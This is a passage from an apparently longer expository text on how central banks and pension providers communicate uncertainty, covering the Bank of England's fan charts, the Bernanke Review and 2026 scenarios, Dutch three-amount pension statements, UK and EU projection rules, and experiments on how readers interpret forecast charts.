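The central projection is exactly on target, but inflation has a two-in-three chance of being above it. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected to using the mode as the central projection. The Bank defined monetary stability in terms of average inflation over a number of years, and the mode understates the average when the risks are skewed upwards. Choosing the mode makes sense only for a forecaster who considers every error equally bad, however small. Wallis proposed a chart with equal probability above and below the band, as in the last row of the table.

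The Bank chose the skew by thinking through scenarios. When several building societies became banks in 1997, for example, their members received windfalls, and the Bank thought people were more likely to spend them faster than it had assumed, rather than more slowly. Staff would estimate how much such an alternative would change inflation, and the committee would give it a probability. An alternative that added 1 point to inflation and had a 20 percent chance would contribute 0.2 points to the skew. Readers saw only the total, so they could not distinguish this from a 2 percent chance of an extra 10 points, which would contribute the same amount but which a central bank would prepare for quite differently.

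Prices rose much faster after 2021 than the Bank had forecast. At a press conference in November 2022, Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor, described the skew in the Bank's fan chart as historically large and called it "our way of quantifying that upside risk on inflation". Anyone who quoted only the chart's central line would have missed this warning. Exante Data, in *Who knew about the skew?*, complained to investors that the chart helped hide "mortgage dominance" over the Bank.

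### The Bernanke Review

The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review how it makes and communicates forecasts. Governor Andrew Bailey called the review a "once in a lifetime" opportunity, according to King's College London's *A new e-book collects leading economists' reactions to the Bernanke Review*. Bernanke published twelve recommendations on 12 April 2024.

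Bernanke wrote that fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations", received little attention from the public and "should be eliminated", according to *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, a report by the financial news service MNI. He recommended that the Bank regularly publish alternative scenarios instead and put less emphasis on the central forecast.

Bernanke's concern about the central forecast was its assumption about interest rates, which by then was that they would follow the path implied by financial markets. If the forecast still showed inflation missing 2 percent two or three years ahead, readers concluded that the committee disagreed with the markets. Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, explains in the speech *Central reservations* that the forecast often became an unofficial signal about future rates. The committee sometimes adjusted it by judgement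 to give the right signal.

The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review as careful and thorough, and accepted all twelve recommendations. Outsiders mostly approved too. In *What the Bernanke review says about the state of forecasting*, Oxford Economics was baffled that the Bank had preferred the "flawed fan chart concept" to scenarios, but was more worried by the state of the Bank's main economic model. The Economics Observatory, a website where economists explain policy questions, called the failings Bernanke found "important, worrying and often surprising".

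Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review* collects responses from people who follow the Bank closely and includes a chapter on what should replace the fan charts. One of the responses, Hendry and Muellbauer's *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting* (2024), welcomed Bernanke's review, called its language diplomatic and added further failings. Aikman and Barwell's *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (2026) later summarised the debate. Contributors discussed the recommendations and asked why the review had left some questions open, such as whether the committee should publish its preferred path for interest rates.

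Before the review, former deputy governor Charles Bean told MNI that scenarios had more support than published rate paths (MNI's *Clear case for BOE alternative scenarios*). The Bank published alternative scenarios in May 2025, but each assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by markets. Robinson, in *BOE Needs Scenario Rate Paths*, reported Bean's view that scenarios without a policy response were uninformative. Readers could see that inflation might be higher, but not how the Bank would respond.

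### April 2026: three scenarios and no central forecast

In February 2026 the Bank of England expected inflation to return to about 2 percent within months. Then the war in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies, and oil rose from about $64 a barrel to about $100. The Bank's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) presented three scenarios "without any one being designated as a central projection".

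The scenarios differ mainly in the path of oil and gas prices and the strength of second-round effects, which occur when workers ask for higher wages and firms charge higher prices because more expensive energy has increased their costs.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest oil price per barrel | $108 | $108 | $130 |
| Oil price at the end, in 2029 | $72 | $81 | $92 |
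| Highest gas price, pence per therm | 114 | 114 | 211 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong |
| Highest inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation, second quarter of 2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation, second quarter of 2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

In scenario A, energy prices follow the futures curve, the prices traders agree on today for energy delivered later. In B, they follow the same curve for six months and then fall more slowly. In C, they jump to a level that option prices implied was very unlikely. Unlike in B and C, households in A also save more than usual, and the weaker demand helps to prevent second-round effects.

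Scenario B's peak is 0.1 points above A's and 2.5 points below C's, so the middle scenario is near the bottom of the range. Taylor put C's energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile and considered A and B reasonably central. Weighting the three scenarios equally would give an extreme case a third of the weight and produce average inflation of 3.9 percent for the second quarter of 2027, well above B.

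The Bank's staff still published a single-path forecast for the next six months, which put inflation at 3.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The report noted that this was consistent with scenarios A and B and that inflation would be higher under C. Careful readers could therefore work out that the staff did not expect C, at least in the near term.

### Why the Bank showed three combinations out of nine

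Two inputs with three settings each give nine combinations, and the table shows the named ones. The letter T, for "traditional", comes from Taylor, and Scenario M comes from a speech by another committee member, Megan Greene.

| Energy prices | No second-round effects | Central judgement on second-round effects | Stronger second-round effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures curve | A | T | – |
| More persistent shock | – | B | M |
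| Adverse shock | – | – | C |

The April report contained only the diagonal scenarios, A, B and C. The committee raised both inputs together because it judged that a larger and longer rise in energy prices would be more likely to affect wages and other prices. Taylor also suggests that the diagonal "may not be a choice but an inevitability" if the energy shock causes the change in wages.

This is a strong assumption about how the inputs are linked. If the three settings of each input were equally likely, the published scenarios would cover only a third of the probability with independent inputs, but all of it if the inputs always moved together. The Social Security Trustees similarly move all their inputs in the same direction, which makes their outer scenarios extreme.

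Changing energy prices and the wage response together also makes their effects hard to separate. Inflation in the second quarter of 2027 is 2.4 percentage points higher in scenario C than in scenario B. By the Bank's figures, half of that difference comes from the direct effect on fuel and household energy bills. But readers could not see how C's energy prices would affect inflation if wages responded only modestly.

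In June, Taylor plotted all nine combinations, using rough calculations for the missing six. Inflation in the first year depends mostly on energy prices. The strength of second-round effects makes little difference until the second and third years, when the paths separate. Early data could therefore show which energy price scenario the economy was in long before they showed how strong the second-round effects were.

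### The forecast that the Bank left out

Scenario T is the forecast the Bank would have published under its usual method, with energy prices from the futures curve and its normal judgement about second-round effects. It lies between A and B, so anyone who took B, the middle scenario, for the central forecast expected somewhat too much inflation.

The mistake was numerically small. In the quarters the Bank tabulated, A and B never differ by more than half a point, and T and B differ by less than that. The mistake mattered more for interest rates. With T, Taylor thought Bank Rate should resume falling towards 3 percent. With B, inflation returned to exactly 2.0 percent on the market path, which had rates rising above 4 percent. Under the old convention, readers would have understood that as the committee endorsing the market path.

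Taylor credits Charles Goodhart, an economist and former committee member, with the warning that when there is an odd number of scenarios, people tend to assume the middle one is central even when it is not. An even number avoids this because no scenario is in the middle. Taylor also suggests giving readers some guidance about probabilities, which would help with any number of scenarios.

The main argument in Taylor's speech is that a central forecast exists whether or not the Bank prints it, because forecasters build every scenario by changing one. In a footnote, Taylor writes the forecast as F = f(D; M), where D stands for data inputs such as energy prices and M for the model's parameters, such as how strongly wages respond. A small change in the forecast is then

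dF = f_D dD + f_M dM

The first term is the effect of changing the data, and the second is that of changing the model. Taylor concludes that if the baseline is wrong, so is every scenario built from it. For example, the Bank repeatedly had to revise its inflation forecast down between February 2025 and February 2026. Taylor blames this partly on market interest rates, which include extra compensation for risk and so were higher than the rates investors expected.

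The formula requires a starting point for each scenario, but that point doesn't have to be the most likely outcome. The April report, for example, compared its scenarios with February's forecast, which the war had already made obsolete. Taylor's case for publishing the central forecast rests more on readers' needs. Households, firms and investors want to know the most likely path, and if the Bank doesn't publish one, markets and commentators will produce their own.

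### How readers used the three scenarios

Commentators quickly added descriptive labels to the lettered scenarios. Reuters (2026) labelled Scenario A "least inflationary" on the day of publication. It also reversed one assumption, writing that households would prioritise spending, when the Bank had written that they would prioritise saving. In May, investingLive, a website for traders, called A mild, B moderate and C severe. "Moderate" could suggest that B is the expected case, although the website did not call it a forecast.

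Policymakers used the lettered scenarios to explain what they would do under different conditions. investingLive reported that Swati Dhingra, a committee member, thought policy was already tight enough that rates would not need to rise under Scenario B. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said the Bank would have to act quickly in a long conflict with pronounced second-round effects, which is close to Scenario C. Such statements help investors anticipate how the Bank would react, and would be hard to make from a fan chart.

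Financial markets reacted mildly. Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026), a note from an investment bank, reports that traders cut the number of quarter-point rate rises they expected by the end of the year from 3 to 2.6. The committee had also voted 8–1 that day to hold rates, so this change does not show how traders read the scenarios. A Bank survey gives better evidence. It asked market participants where Bank Rate would be under each scenario, and according to Taylor, their answers differed between scenarios roughly as the Bank's approach would imply.

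Even Taylor needed a single number to compare the Bank's inflation outlook in April and June. The speech compares the 3¼ percent peak in inflation that the Bank expected in June with "the 3¾% projection in the April MPR". The April report had no such central projection, but the figure matches the peak in Scenario B, rounded to the nearest quarter point.

### Why scenarios can suit a large shock

The Bank had good reasons to use scenarios in April. It usually bases its central forecast on futures prices, which it thought might understate the damage to energy supplies. In May, Governor Bailey called the futures curves fairly benign compared with the damage to gas infrastructure. A central forecast based on them would have highlighted a path he found optimistic.

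The Bank had done something similar once before, early in the pandemic. In May 2020 it replaced the central projection and fan chart with one "illustrative scenario". Taylor points out that this scenario still represented the committee's best guess, which none of the April 2026 scenarios did.

A fan chart based on past forecast errors is least reliable when a shock is unlike past ones. After a very large shock, the modeller either includes the resulting errors, which makes the fan too wide to be useful, or leaves them out and understates the risk of another such shock. The usual fan chart also assumes a probability distribution with a single peak. In 2020 the economy's future depended on whether a vaccine would arrive in time, and the average of the two possible futures was a poor guide to either. A takeoff model with a threshold can also produce two separate peaks, as in the earlier example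 where takeoff lasts 3 years or 10 but never 7.5.

Britton and colleagues foresaw this problem in 1998. They wrote that the Bank could choose a distribution with two humps if two distinct outcomes were about equally likely. Such a distribution would show readers the two possibilities, but not what would cause them.

The Bank's forecast errors are another reason to use scenarios. In an evaluation published in January 2026, the Bank attributed much of its largest inflation error, at the end of 2022, to changes in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine and to other global factors. Taylor cites this finding to defend the central forecast, since nobody could have known those prices in advance. But the finding also suggests that the most useful addition would have been a forecast that assumed higher energy prices, which readers could have used when prices rose.

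The April report also partly answered Bean's complaint. Besides the results with market interest rates, it showed what simple policy rules would recommend in each scenario. In scenario C, Bank Rate rises from 3.75 to about 5.25 percent by early 2027 in one staff simulation. The Bank warned that these rules assume everyone knows which scenario is under way, but the committee must choose one rate for all of them.

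Scenarios made it harder for the committee to present a single view. Members now publish individual paragraphs with the minutes, and Taylor notes that they disagree about how likely and how important the scenarios are. Without an agreed probability for each scenario, readers have to work out the committee's view from nine separate accounts.

### The central projection returns

The Bank of England's July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again has a central projection, which most of the committee considered a reasonable baseline. It also has fan charts, two years after the Bank accepted advice to eliminate them. Their design is simpler than in 1996. Each fan has three shades, each covering 30 percent of the probability, and its width is based entirely on forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic.

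The committee no longer uses the skew of the fan chart to express its judgement of the risks. In July it believed that high inflation was a greater risk than low inflation, and it used the scenarios to show this. In the "adverse" scenario, inflation in the third quarter of 2027 is 1.5 percentage points above the central projection of 2.6 percent, while in the "milder" one it is only 0.2 points below. To help choose the scenarios, the Bank used a new staff method that checks the range of a set of scenarios against a probability distribution.

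This division solves one of the problems of the old chart, because readers can tell the statistics from the judgement. However, the Bank attached no probabilities to the scenarios, so readers knew that the risks were skewed upwards but not by how much.

Within about three months, the Bank's central projection for inflation was worse than July's adverse scenario. UK gas futures rose by about 65 percent on average between July and late October, slightly more than the 60 percent or so that the adverse scenario had assumed. The Bank of England's next *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), for November, projected inflation of about 5 percent for the second quarter of 2027. The adverse scenario had given 4.5 percent for that quarter, and July's central projection had inflation peaking at 3.2 percent and then falling.

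A reader who had noticed the rise in gas prices and switched to the adverse scenario would have been about half a point too low, a much smaller error than from staying with the central projection. The fan chart offered no way to make that switch. But a reader who took the two July scenarios as limits would have been wrong, as readers of the blue band were in the 1990s. April's wider set contained the November projection, which lies about three-quarters of the way from B to C. These comparisons are all between projections, and actual inflation in 2027 may differ from any of them.

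The Bank raised Bank Rate to 4 percent in November and kept the July format of a central projection, fan charts and two scenarios. One scenario, "weaker demand", uses the same energy prices as the central projection, but households and firms spend less and there are no second-round effects. Inflation at the end of 2028 is 1.2 percent in this scenario and 2.0 percent in the central projection. Readers can therefore see the effect of changing only the domestic economy, which they could not do with the April diagonal.

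Once the Bank published a central projection again, that projection became the headline. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, put the single peak in the title of its press release, *Bank pushes up inflation peak to 4.9 per cent*, and used the Bank's outlook to calculate a £670 blow to the average private-sector salary. In the adverse scenario, inflation is still 5.5 percent at the end of 2027, when it has fallen to 4.0 percent in the central projection.

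### What other central banks do

The Bank of England's return to a mixture of formats matches practice at other central banks. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026) compares the publications of 25 central banks in 2006, 2012, 2019 and 2025. It appeared in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The study dates the first fan chart to the Bank of England's 1993 report, which had the blue band.

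| How central banks describe uncertainty about the economy | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Fan charts | Almost 75% |
| Discussion of risks in words | Almost 70% |
| Scenarios | About 45% |

Only about a quarter of these central banks published scenarios before the pandemic. The share with fan charts has barely fallen since 2019, so most banks that adopted scenarios added them to what they already published. Some have made fan charts less prominent. Norway's central bank, for example, shows its forecasts as single lines at the front of its report and puts the fan charts near the end, where it discusses past errors.

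The BIS study finds that the main difficulties are choosing scenarios and deciding how severe to make them. Central banks rarely show more than one or two at a time, so the risks they choose can seem more important than those they leave out. In July the Bank of England named extreme weather and demand for AI hardware, which was raising microchip prices, as risks to inflation, but it published no scenario for either. A mild scenario is more likely but adds little to the central forecast, while a severe one adds more but may seem too improbable to matter.

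Some central banks publish scenarios only when there is an obvious risk to explore, as Canada's did for US tariffs in April 2025. The European Central Bank continuously reviews a library of scenarios so that it can publish one quickly. Taylor would like the Bank of England to learn from this, since designing scenarios at the last minute makes the choice of risks less systematic.

A scenario changes once the central bank reacts to it. In a BIS simulation, a surge in demand would raise inflation by 2 percentage points over two years if nothing else changed, but higher interest rates halve the increase. The study recommends publishing both versions. The version with higher rates makes the danger look small when shown alone, and people may wonder why rates need to rise. Showing only the other version may suggest that the central bank would let inflation rise.

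## Pension statements that show savers three amounts

The Bank of England's three scenarios of April 2026 had labels but no probabilities. Dutch pension statements also show three labelled results: an expected, a pessimistic and an optimistic pension. These look like scenarios to the saver, but each is an exact percentile of a stochastic projection, which the pension provider produces by running thousands of simulations.

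### From 2,000 simulations to three amounts

A Dutch law of 2015 requires pension providers to show savers how uncertain their pension is and what it will buy. *Pensioenkeuzes presenteren als navigatiemetafoor biedt onvoldoende richting* (2020), an article in the economics journal ESB, explains that savers now bear more risk than they used to. The three amounts have appeared since 2019 on a national website that combines a saver's state and workplace pensions, and since 2020 on providers' yearly statements.

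Each quarter the Dutch central bank publishes a common set of economic scenarios, each with one possible path for interest rates, inflation and share prices. Under the general method in the Staatscourant (2018), the government gazette, the provider calculates as realistically as possible what its own policy would pay the saver in each scenario, then adjusts for that scenario's inflation. This gives one pension in today's euros per scenario. The Staatscourant also describes another method, in which the provider multiplies the pension already built up and the pension still to come by separate purchasing-power factors.

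Under both methods, the pessimistic, expected and optimistic amounts are the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the results. The expected amount is therefore a median, although statisticians use "expected" for the mean. Providers use 2,000 scenarios, so about 100 results lie below the pessimistic amount and about 100 above the optimistic one.

The pessimistic amount comes with no description of the economy that would produce it. The Bank's Scenario C described the same economy for everybody, but a scenario that puts a 30-year-old's pension at the 5th percentile may be an ordinary one for someone about to retire.

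The common set of scenarios stops providers from making their pensions look better by assuming higher returns, but it still depends on judgement. *De uniforme scenarioset voor pensioenberekeningen*, a paper from CPB, the government's economic forecasting agency, says that expert opinions about inflation, interest rates and share returns determine the median pension. An expert commentary published by DNB, the central bank, describes a revision made after providers complained that the interest rate path was too optimistic. Providers also have some freedom in the calculation. *Opzet formules toepassing Uniforme Rekenmethodiek generieke methode premieovereenkomsten* (2019), a guide for insurers from Verbond van Verzekeraars, calls its formulas only one possible way to apply the method.

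### The road-sign graphic

On the statement, three arrows start from the pension the saver has built up so far. A thick, dark arrow runs straight up to the expected amount. A dashed arrow bends left to the amount "if things go badly", and another bends right to the amount "if things go well". The designers borrowed the idea from car navigation, where the route is known but traffic can change the arrival time.

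The two dashed arrows bend equally far, but the pessimistic and optimistic amounts usually aren't equally far from the expected one. In *Visuele communicatie van onzekere pensioenuitkeringen*, Van Weelden, Jongenelen and colleagues (2022) discuss an example with an expected pension of €1,300 a month, where the pessimistic amount is €460 lower and the optimistic one only €100 higher. Much of this asymmetry comes from the traditional Dutch system, under which a fund could raise pensions fully in line with prices in a good economy but might freeze or even cut them in a bad one.

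Van Weelden and colleagues also warn that people read lines as paths. Three arrows can therefore suggest that only three outcomes exist, and the outer arrows can look like limits.

### The tests of 2017

The ministry of social affairs commissioned tests before it introduced the graphic. Heinen and Zondervan (2017), in *Onderzoeksvoorstel Pensioencommunicatie*, report two rounds of tests that used a fictional saver, Robin. Robin's expected pension is €1,920 a month, with a pessimistic amount of €1,590 and an optimistic amount of €1,980.

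In the first round, 327 people each saw one of six versions: three designs, each in black and white and in colour. The simplest design had no explanation, the second had short texts that appeared when the reader clicked on an amount, and the third added a second picture about purchasing power. Readers of the colour version with short texts did best, answering half of the 18 knowledge questions correctly. The second picture led more people to mention purchasing power, but readers of the colour version with that picture answered only 37 percent of the questions correctly.

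The researchers kept the short texts but rewrote them to compare each amount with Robin's current salary. For example, they described the pessimistic amount as €410 a month less than Robin earned. They then tested the new version on 106 other people. The table compares their answers with those of the 111 people who saw the same design in the first round.

| Statement | Right answer | Correct, first round | Correct, second round |
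|---|---|---|---|
| The exact outcome is not yet fixed | True | 76% | 82% |
| Robin is guaranteed €1,920 a month | False | 77% | 78% |
| Amounts other than these three are possible | True | 66% | 72% |
| Robin already has a right to the expected pension | False | 64% | 57% |
| The amounts already allow for inflation | True | 21% | 31% |
| Ending above the expected amount is as likely as ending below it | True | 33% | 27% |
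| Robin is more likely to get €1,590 than €1,980 | False | 23% | 24% |

Most people understood that the pension was uncertain, and few took the expected amount for a guarantee, but most did not understand how the probability was spread. Scores on the last two statements were below the roughly 50 percent that guessing between true and false would give, so people either leaned the wrong way or gave no answer.

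Rewriting the texts barely changed the overall score, from 48 to 49 percent. The share of people who said the picture gave them confidence fell from 61 to 50 percent, though with groups this small the difference could be chance. Heinen and Zondervan concluded that the graphic conveyed uncertainty but that no version made purchasing power clear. They also counted the goal of avoiding confusion as met because people said they were not confused, even though the same people had answered about half the questions wrongly.

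If Robin's pessimistic, expected and optimistic amounts of €1,590, €1,920 and €1,980 were real 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, 45 percent of the simulations would fall in the €330 between the first two and another 45 percent in the €60 between the last two. The average probability per euro would be more than five times as high in the upper range as in the lower one, so the most likely amount could easily be higher than the expected amount. One person suggested replacing the three circles with a spread that showed the probabilities, but the ministry kept the three amounts.

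### Savers and their own figures

More than two years after the graphic came into use, the ministry commissioned a second study, this time with real amounts. In July 2022 researchers held 28 one-hour interviews in which workers and pensioners looked at their own statements. Bakker and Dankfort (2022), in *Begrip en interpretatie navigatiemetafoor en pensioenscenario's*, report that nearly all of them had never consciously seen the graphic before, including some who had already looked at their statements.

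Interviewees took the middle amount as the most likely one because its arrow was the largest and darkest and went straight on, but few expected to receive it. They expected their own pension to fall between the middle and the low amount, and some planned around the low one. They mentioned high inflation, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and preferred not to count on money that might not come. This fits the 2017 answers, in which few people saw the two directions as equally likely. Planning for less than the middle amount is a sensible way to budget, but it is too pessimistic as a forecast if the percentiles are right, because half the probability lies above the middle amount.

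Some people, mainly those with less education or low literacy, thought that only the three amounts were possible. The amounts were so specific that they felt final. Others understood that the amounts showed a range, but often took the lowest and highest as the minimum and maximum possible. In fact, one simulation in twenty ends below the low amount. The researchers found little sign that people thought the three outcomes equally likely.

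Pensioners had the opposite problem. Some believed that their pension could rise but never fall, so the low amount alarmed them. Inflation caused part of the confusion, because a pension can lose purchasing power while the payment stays the same. Workers also missed that the amounts were already adjusted for inflation. They compared the monthly amounts with their current income, as the designers had hoped, but then subtracted more for future price rises, counting inflation twice.

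The Dutch pensions minister told parliament in the letter *Toekomst pensioenstelsel* (Minister voor Armoedebeleid, Participatie en Pensioenen, 2023) that savers understood the graphic's intended messages well enough, and saw no reason to change the graphic or study it further. The ministry had tested whether savers understood that the amounts were their own, that they were in today's euros and that the pension could turn out better or worse. A saver could understand all three points and still believe that the low amount was guaranteed.

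Interviews with 28 people can show which misreadings occur but not how common they are. Van Weelden and colleagues measured probability judgements in an experiment with 186 people. Each person saw one of three designs (the arrows, a spray of eleven lines, or a shaded area that faded towards the edges) and rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely each of seven amounts was. For the pessimistic amount, people who saw the arrows gave ratings 0.86 points higher than those who saw the lines and 0.59 points higher than those who saw the shading. Ratings of the other six amounts were similar across the designs.

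The arrows therefore made the pessimistic outcome look more likely, but the researchers call the differences small. People felt fairly sure of their answers in every design, and surest about the amounts beyond the outer arrows, which they rated as very unlikely. The experiment doesn't show whether they thought those amounts were impossible. Its results are also limited because the pensions were fictional, almost half the participants had a university degree, and the researchers lost a quarter of the data to a fault in the questionnaire.

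### What savers do with the range

None of these studies followed savers to see whether they changed their plans, so the only evidence on behaviour is what 28 people said in interviews. Some talked about working more, finding a job with a better pension or investing on their own. Others could not afford any of this, or felt that the outcome would depend on the economy. One 54-year-old said that savers can only wait and see, unlike a driver, who can choose whether to turn.

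People whose three amounts were all enough to live on felt reassured and saw no need to act. A wide gap between the amounts made the information more relevant but left some people unsure what to count on. Younger workers, who have the most time to act, gave the amounts the least weight because so much could still change. The ESB article had already argued in 2020 that the graphic gives too little guidance to savers who have to make choices.

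### Amounts that move every quarter

Savers who return to the website may find that the amounts have changed even though their situation has not. In *Wijzigingen in de uniforme scenarioset*, Driessen, Nagel and Werker (2025) compared the central bank's successive scenario sets by simulating a saver who starts investing at 26 and buys a fixed pension at 68. Replacing one quarter's set with another changed the expected, pessimistic and optimistic pensions by up to about 20 percent.

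Much of the movement comes from parameters that the model re-estimates each quarter. Over a 100-year horizon, share volatility, which measures how much returns vary, fell from 21 percent a year in the set for early 2023 to 15.7 percent in the set for the second quarter of 2024. In a separate calculation with a 20-year horizon, Driessen and colleagues lowered share volatility from 20 to 17 percent, which raised the pessimistic outcome from 48 to 53 percent of the median.

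Some of these changes may reflect real news from financial markets, but standard models give little reason to think that one quarter's news affects returns decades later. Driessen and colleagues conclude that economic developments explain at most part of the movement. The three amounts show what could happen under one set of parameter values. Like the Social Security simulations before 2021, they leave out the uncertainty about those values.

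They discuss several remedies:

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the long-run parameters | Amounts change less from quarter to quarter | The uncertainty remains but becomes harder to see |
| Publish several scenario sets | Each amount can become a band | Savers have to understand two kinds of uncertainty at once |
| Abolish the common set | No single model passes for the truth | Providers could choose flattering assumptions |
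| Allow for model error in each use | A change in the set need not force a change of investment policy | Providers may be too slow to react to real changes |

Driessen and colleagues leave the choice to politicians. They suspect that savers treat the amounts as the truth and the pessimistic one as the least they could receive. They did not test this, but the 2022 interviews give it some support.

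Pension providers previously had to use the scenario set for the quarter in which they made their calculation, which did not suit the way they worked. The Staatscourant (2023) published a change to this rule, so two statements from the same year may use different sets.

### After the pension reform

The Netherlands is replacing promised workplace pensions with schemes in which each saver has a pot of money and the pension follows investment returns more closely. The law took effect on 1 July 2023. More than half of all participants had moved to the new system by January 2026, according to the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Voortgangsrapportage monitoring Wet toekomst pensioenen* (2026). The Senate extended the deadline to 1 January 2028, according to *PROview* (2026), a newsletter from the civil servants' fund ABP.

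The three amounts are still used after the change. PMT, the pension fund for the metal and engineering trades, includes them in the letters that compare savers' old and new pensions. Providers now use separate statement models for old and new schemes. The financial markets regulator, AFM, approved the 2026 versions, but in its *Advies UPO-modellen 2026* (2025) it criticised a sentence telling savers that the provider looks each year at whether their pension can go up. In the new system the provider recalculates pensions every year, and they can also go down. The sentence would reinforce the belief that had confused pensioners in the 2022 interviews.

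The regulator also expects savers to struggle with the explanation of how a scheme spreads gains and losses over several years, and has asked the industry to review it annually. The research network Netspar surveyed 14,545 people at seven funds and found that they broadly knew about the new rules. Pensioners and people over 55 understood the reasons for the change less well than younger savers. The survey measured experience of the reform, so it does not replace a new test of the three amounts.

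### Fixed rates in the UK and a bad scenario in the EU

UK savers also see three results, but these don't come from a simulation. The FCA's *COBS 13 Annex 2 Projections*, part of the financial regulator's handbook, requires standard projections at a lower, an intermediate and a higher rate of return, with no probabilities attached. Firms must round the results down and show no more than three significant figures, which at least avoids the false precision that made Dutch amounts look final.

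Professional Adviser's *Personal pension projection rates to be lowered with DC schemes* reported an earlier proposal to reduce the rates for personal pensions. The table shows what £10,000 would grow to over 30 years at each rate, before charges and inflation, rounded as the rules require.

| | Lower | Intermediate | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates at the time | 5%: £43,200 | 7%: £76,100 | 9%: £132,000 |
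| Proposed rates | 2%: £18,100 | 5%: £43,200 | 8%: £100,000 |

The old lower rate became the new intermediate rate, so a result that had illustrated a poor outcome would now illustrate a middling one. A saver who compared the middle projections on an old and a new statement would see a fall of 43 percent. Dutch amounts also change, but their percentile definitions stay the same.

Yearly statutory illustrations follow a different UK standard, set by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the accounting and actuarial regulator. This standard prescribes growth rates for funds according to their volatility. A saver can therefore receive two projections of the same pension based on different assumptions.

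EU law requires less than the Dutch statement provides. According to the Irish Pensions Authority, Ireland's version of the rule says that if a workplace scheme bases its projections on economic scenarios, the statement must include a best estimate and an unfavourable scenario. It must also warn that the final pension may differ. The rule does not require an optimistic amount, and a scheme that projects without scenarios does not have to show an unfavourable one. Member states set the rules for the assumptions, so "unfavourable" need not mean the 5th percentile outside the Netherlands. EIOPA, the EU's pensions supervisor, published example statements in its *Report on the IORP II Pension Benefit Statement Designs* (2020) and revised them after each round of consultation, but national authorities do not have to use them.

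The UK regulator has since proposed a more flexible approach for online tools. FCA's *Adapting our requirements for a changing pensions market* (2025), a consultation that closed in February 2026, proposes that firms show an initial result and then let savers experiment. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, savers could change contributions, rates of return, the date they start drawing the pension and the way they take the money. This would address the complaint of the Dutch interviewees who saw nothing they could do, because savers partly control their contributions and the starting date.

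The Association of British Insurers (ABI) supported dropping the three compulsory projections. The Society of Pension Professionals (SPP, 2026) wanted firms to use stochastic models but warned that these could confuse savers unless firms explained them properly. It also worried that complete freedom for firms would give savers inconsistent experiences across the market.

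## What tests with readers show

Ben Bernanke's 2024 review advised the Bank of England to drop its fan charts, partly because the public paid them little attention. In July 2026 the Bank published *Anchors aweigh?*, a working paper in which McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested how well people read fan charts. They found that readers learn more from a fan chart than from a single line, and that readers who have seen a fan chart react less badly when the forecast turns out wrong. They reported no results for named scenarios, so their evidence supports fan charts over single lines but not over scenarios.

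### Six ways to draw a forecast

The first experiment had 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including economics PhD students, financial journalists and central bank staff. Each person saw five charts of inflation in made-up economies, with eight past periods and three forecast periods, and read a short explanation of each chart. For the fan chart, they read that the darkest area covered outcomes with a 70 percent chance and that the lighter area extended this to 90 percent. The researchers paid a bonus for correct answers.

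The probability question in the table asked how likely inflation was to fall between two given values in the last forecast period.

| Format | Uncertainty shown | Ease of reading, public (1 to 7) | Found the most likely value, public | Read the probability correctly, public | Read the probability correctly, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | None | 5.2 | 80% | Under 1% | 0% |
| Fan chart | 70 and 90 percent bands | 4.4 | 79% | 50% | 80% |
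| Speedometer | A dial for each period, with probabilities printed beside it | 3.5 | 86% | 42% | 65% |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 50 percent box, 99 percent whiskers | 3.9 | 74% | 42% | 29% |
| Range | 99 percent band | 4.0 | 81% | 17% | 6% |
| Dot plot | Nine forecasters' most likely values | 4.2 | 78% | Under 1% | 0% |

Adding uncertainty to a chart did not significantly change how many people found the most likely value. Roughly 80 percent of the public found it in every format, including the point forecast.

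The lowest probability scores are partly due to the scoring method. A point forecast and a dot plot show no probabilities, so the right answer is that one cannot tell. Nearly all the experts recognised this but got no credit for it. More than three-quarters of the public named a probability. The range chart gave only one probability, 99 percent for the whole band. Experts did worse with it than the public, possibly because many of them answered that they needed more information.

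Half the public correctly said they could not tell how much uncertainty a point forecast shows, but the other half thought it showed little. Many people made the same mistake with the dot plot, which shows how much forecasters disagree, not how uncertain the outcome is.

Half the public still misread the probability in the fan chart, and about a third did not recognise that outcomes near the central line were more likely than outcomes far from it. The bands also did not make people more careful about the direction of inflation. When asked to complete a sentence about it, 68 percent of fan chart readers correctly chose "most likely" over "definitely", compared with 70 percent of those who saw only a line.

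McMahon and colleagues rank the fan chart first overall, but this depends partly on how much people liked it. Among the public, the speedometer did slightly better on their combined accuracy score, whatever weight the score gave to finding the central value, but it ranked lower overall because people found it hard to read. Such ratings are a poor guide to understanding. In *Tailoring the visual communication of climate projections for local adaptation practitioners*, Lorenz and colleagues (2015) tested several kinds of chart on people who plan for climate change in Germany and the UK, and found that how well people thought they understood a chart had little to do with how well they understood it.

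### After a forecast miss

In the second experiment, participants saw a forecast that turned out wrong. The abstract gives 1,600 participants, but each person took part twice and the analysis has 1,598 observations, which suggests about 800 people.

Participants first saw 12 years of inflation in an imaginary economy, along with its central bank's past forecasts, and predicted inflation for the next three years. They then saw the bank's own forecast, either as a line or as a fan chart with a 70 or a 90 percent band, and could revise their predictions. Next they learned the first year's inflation, which missed the bank's forecast by a small or large amount in either direction. They revised again, saw the bank's updated forecast, and revised for the last time.

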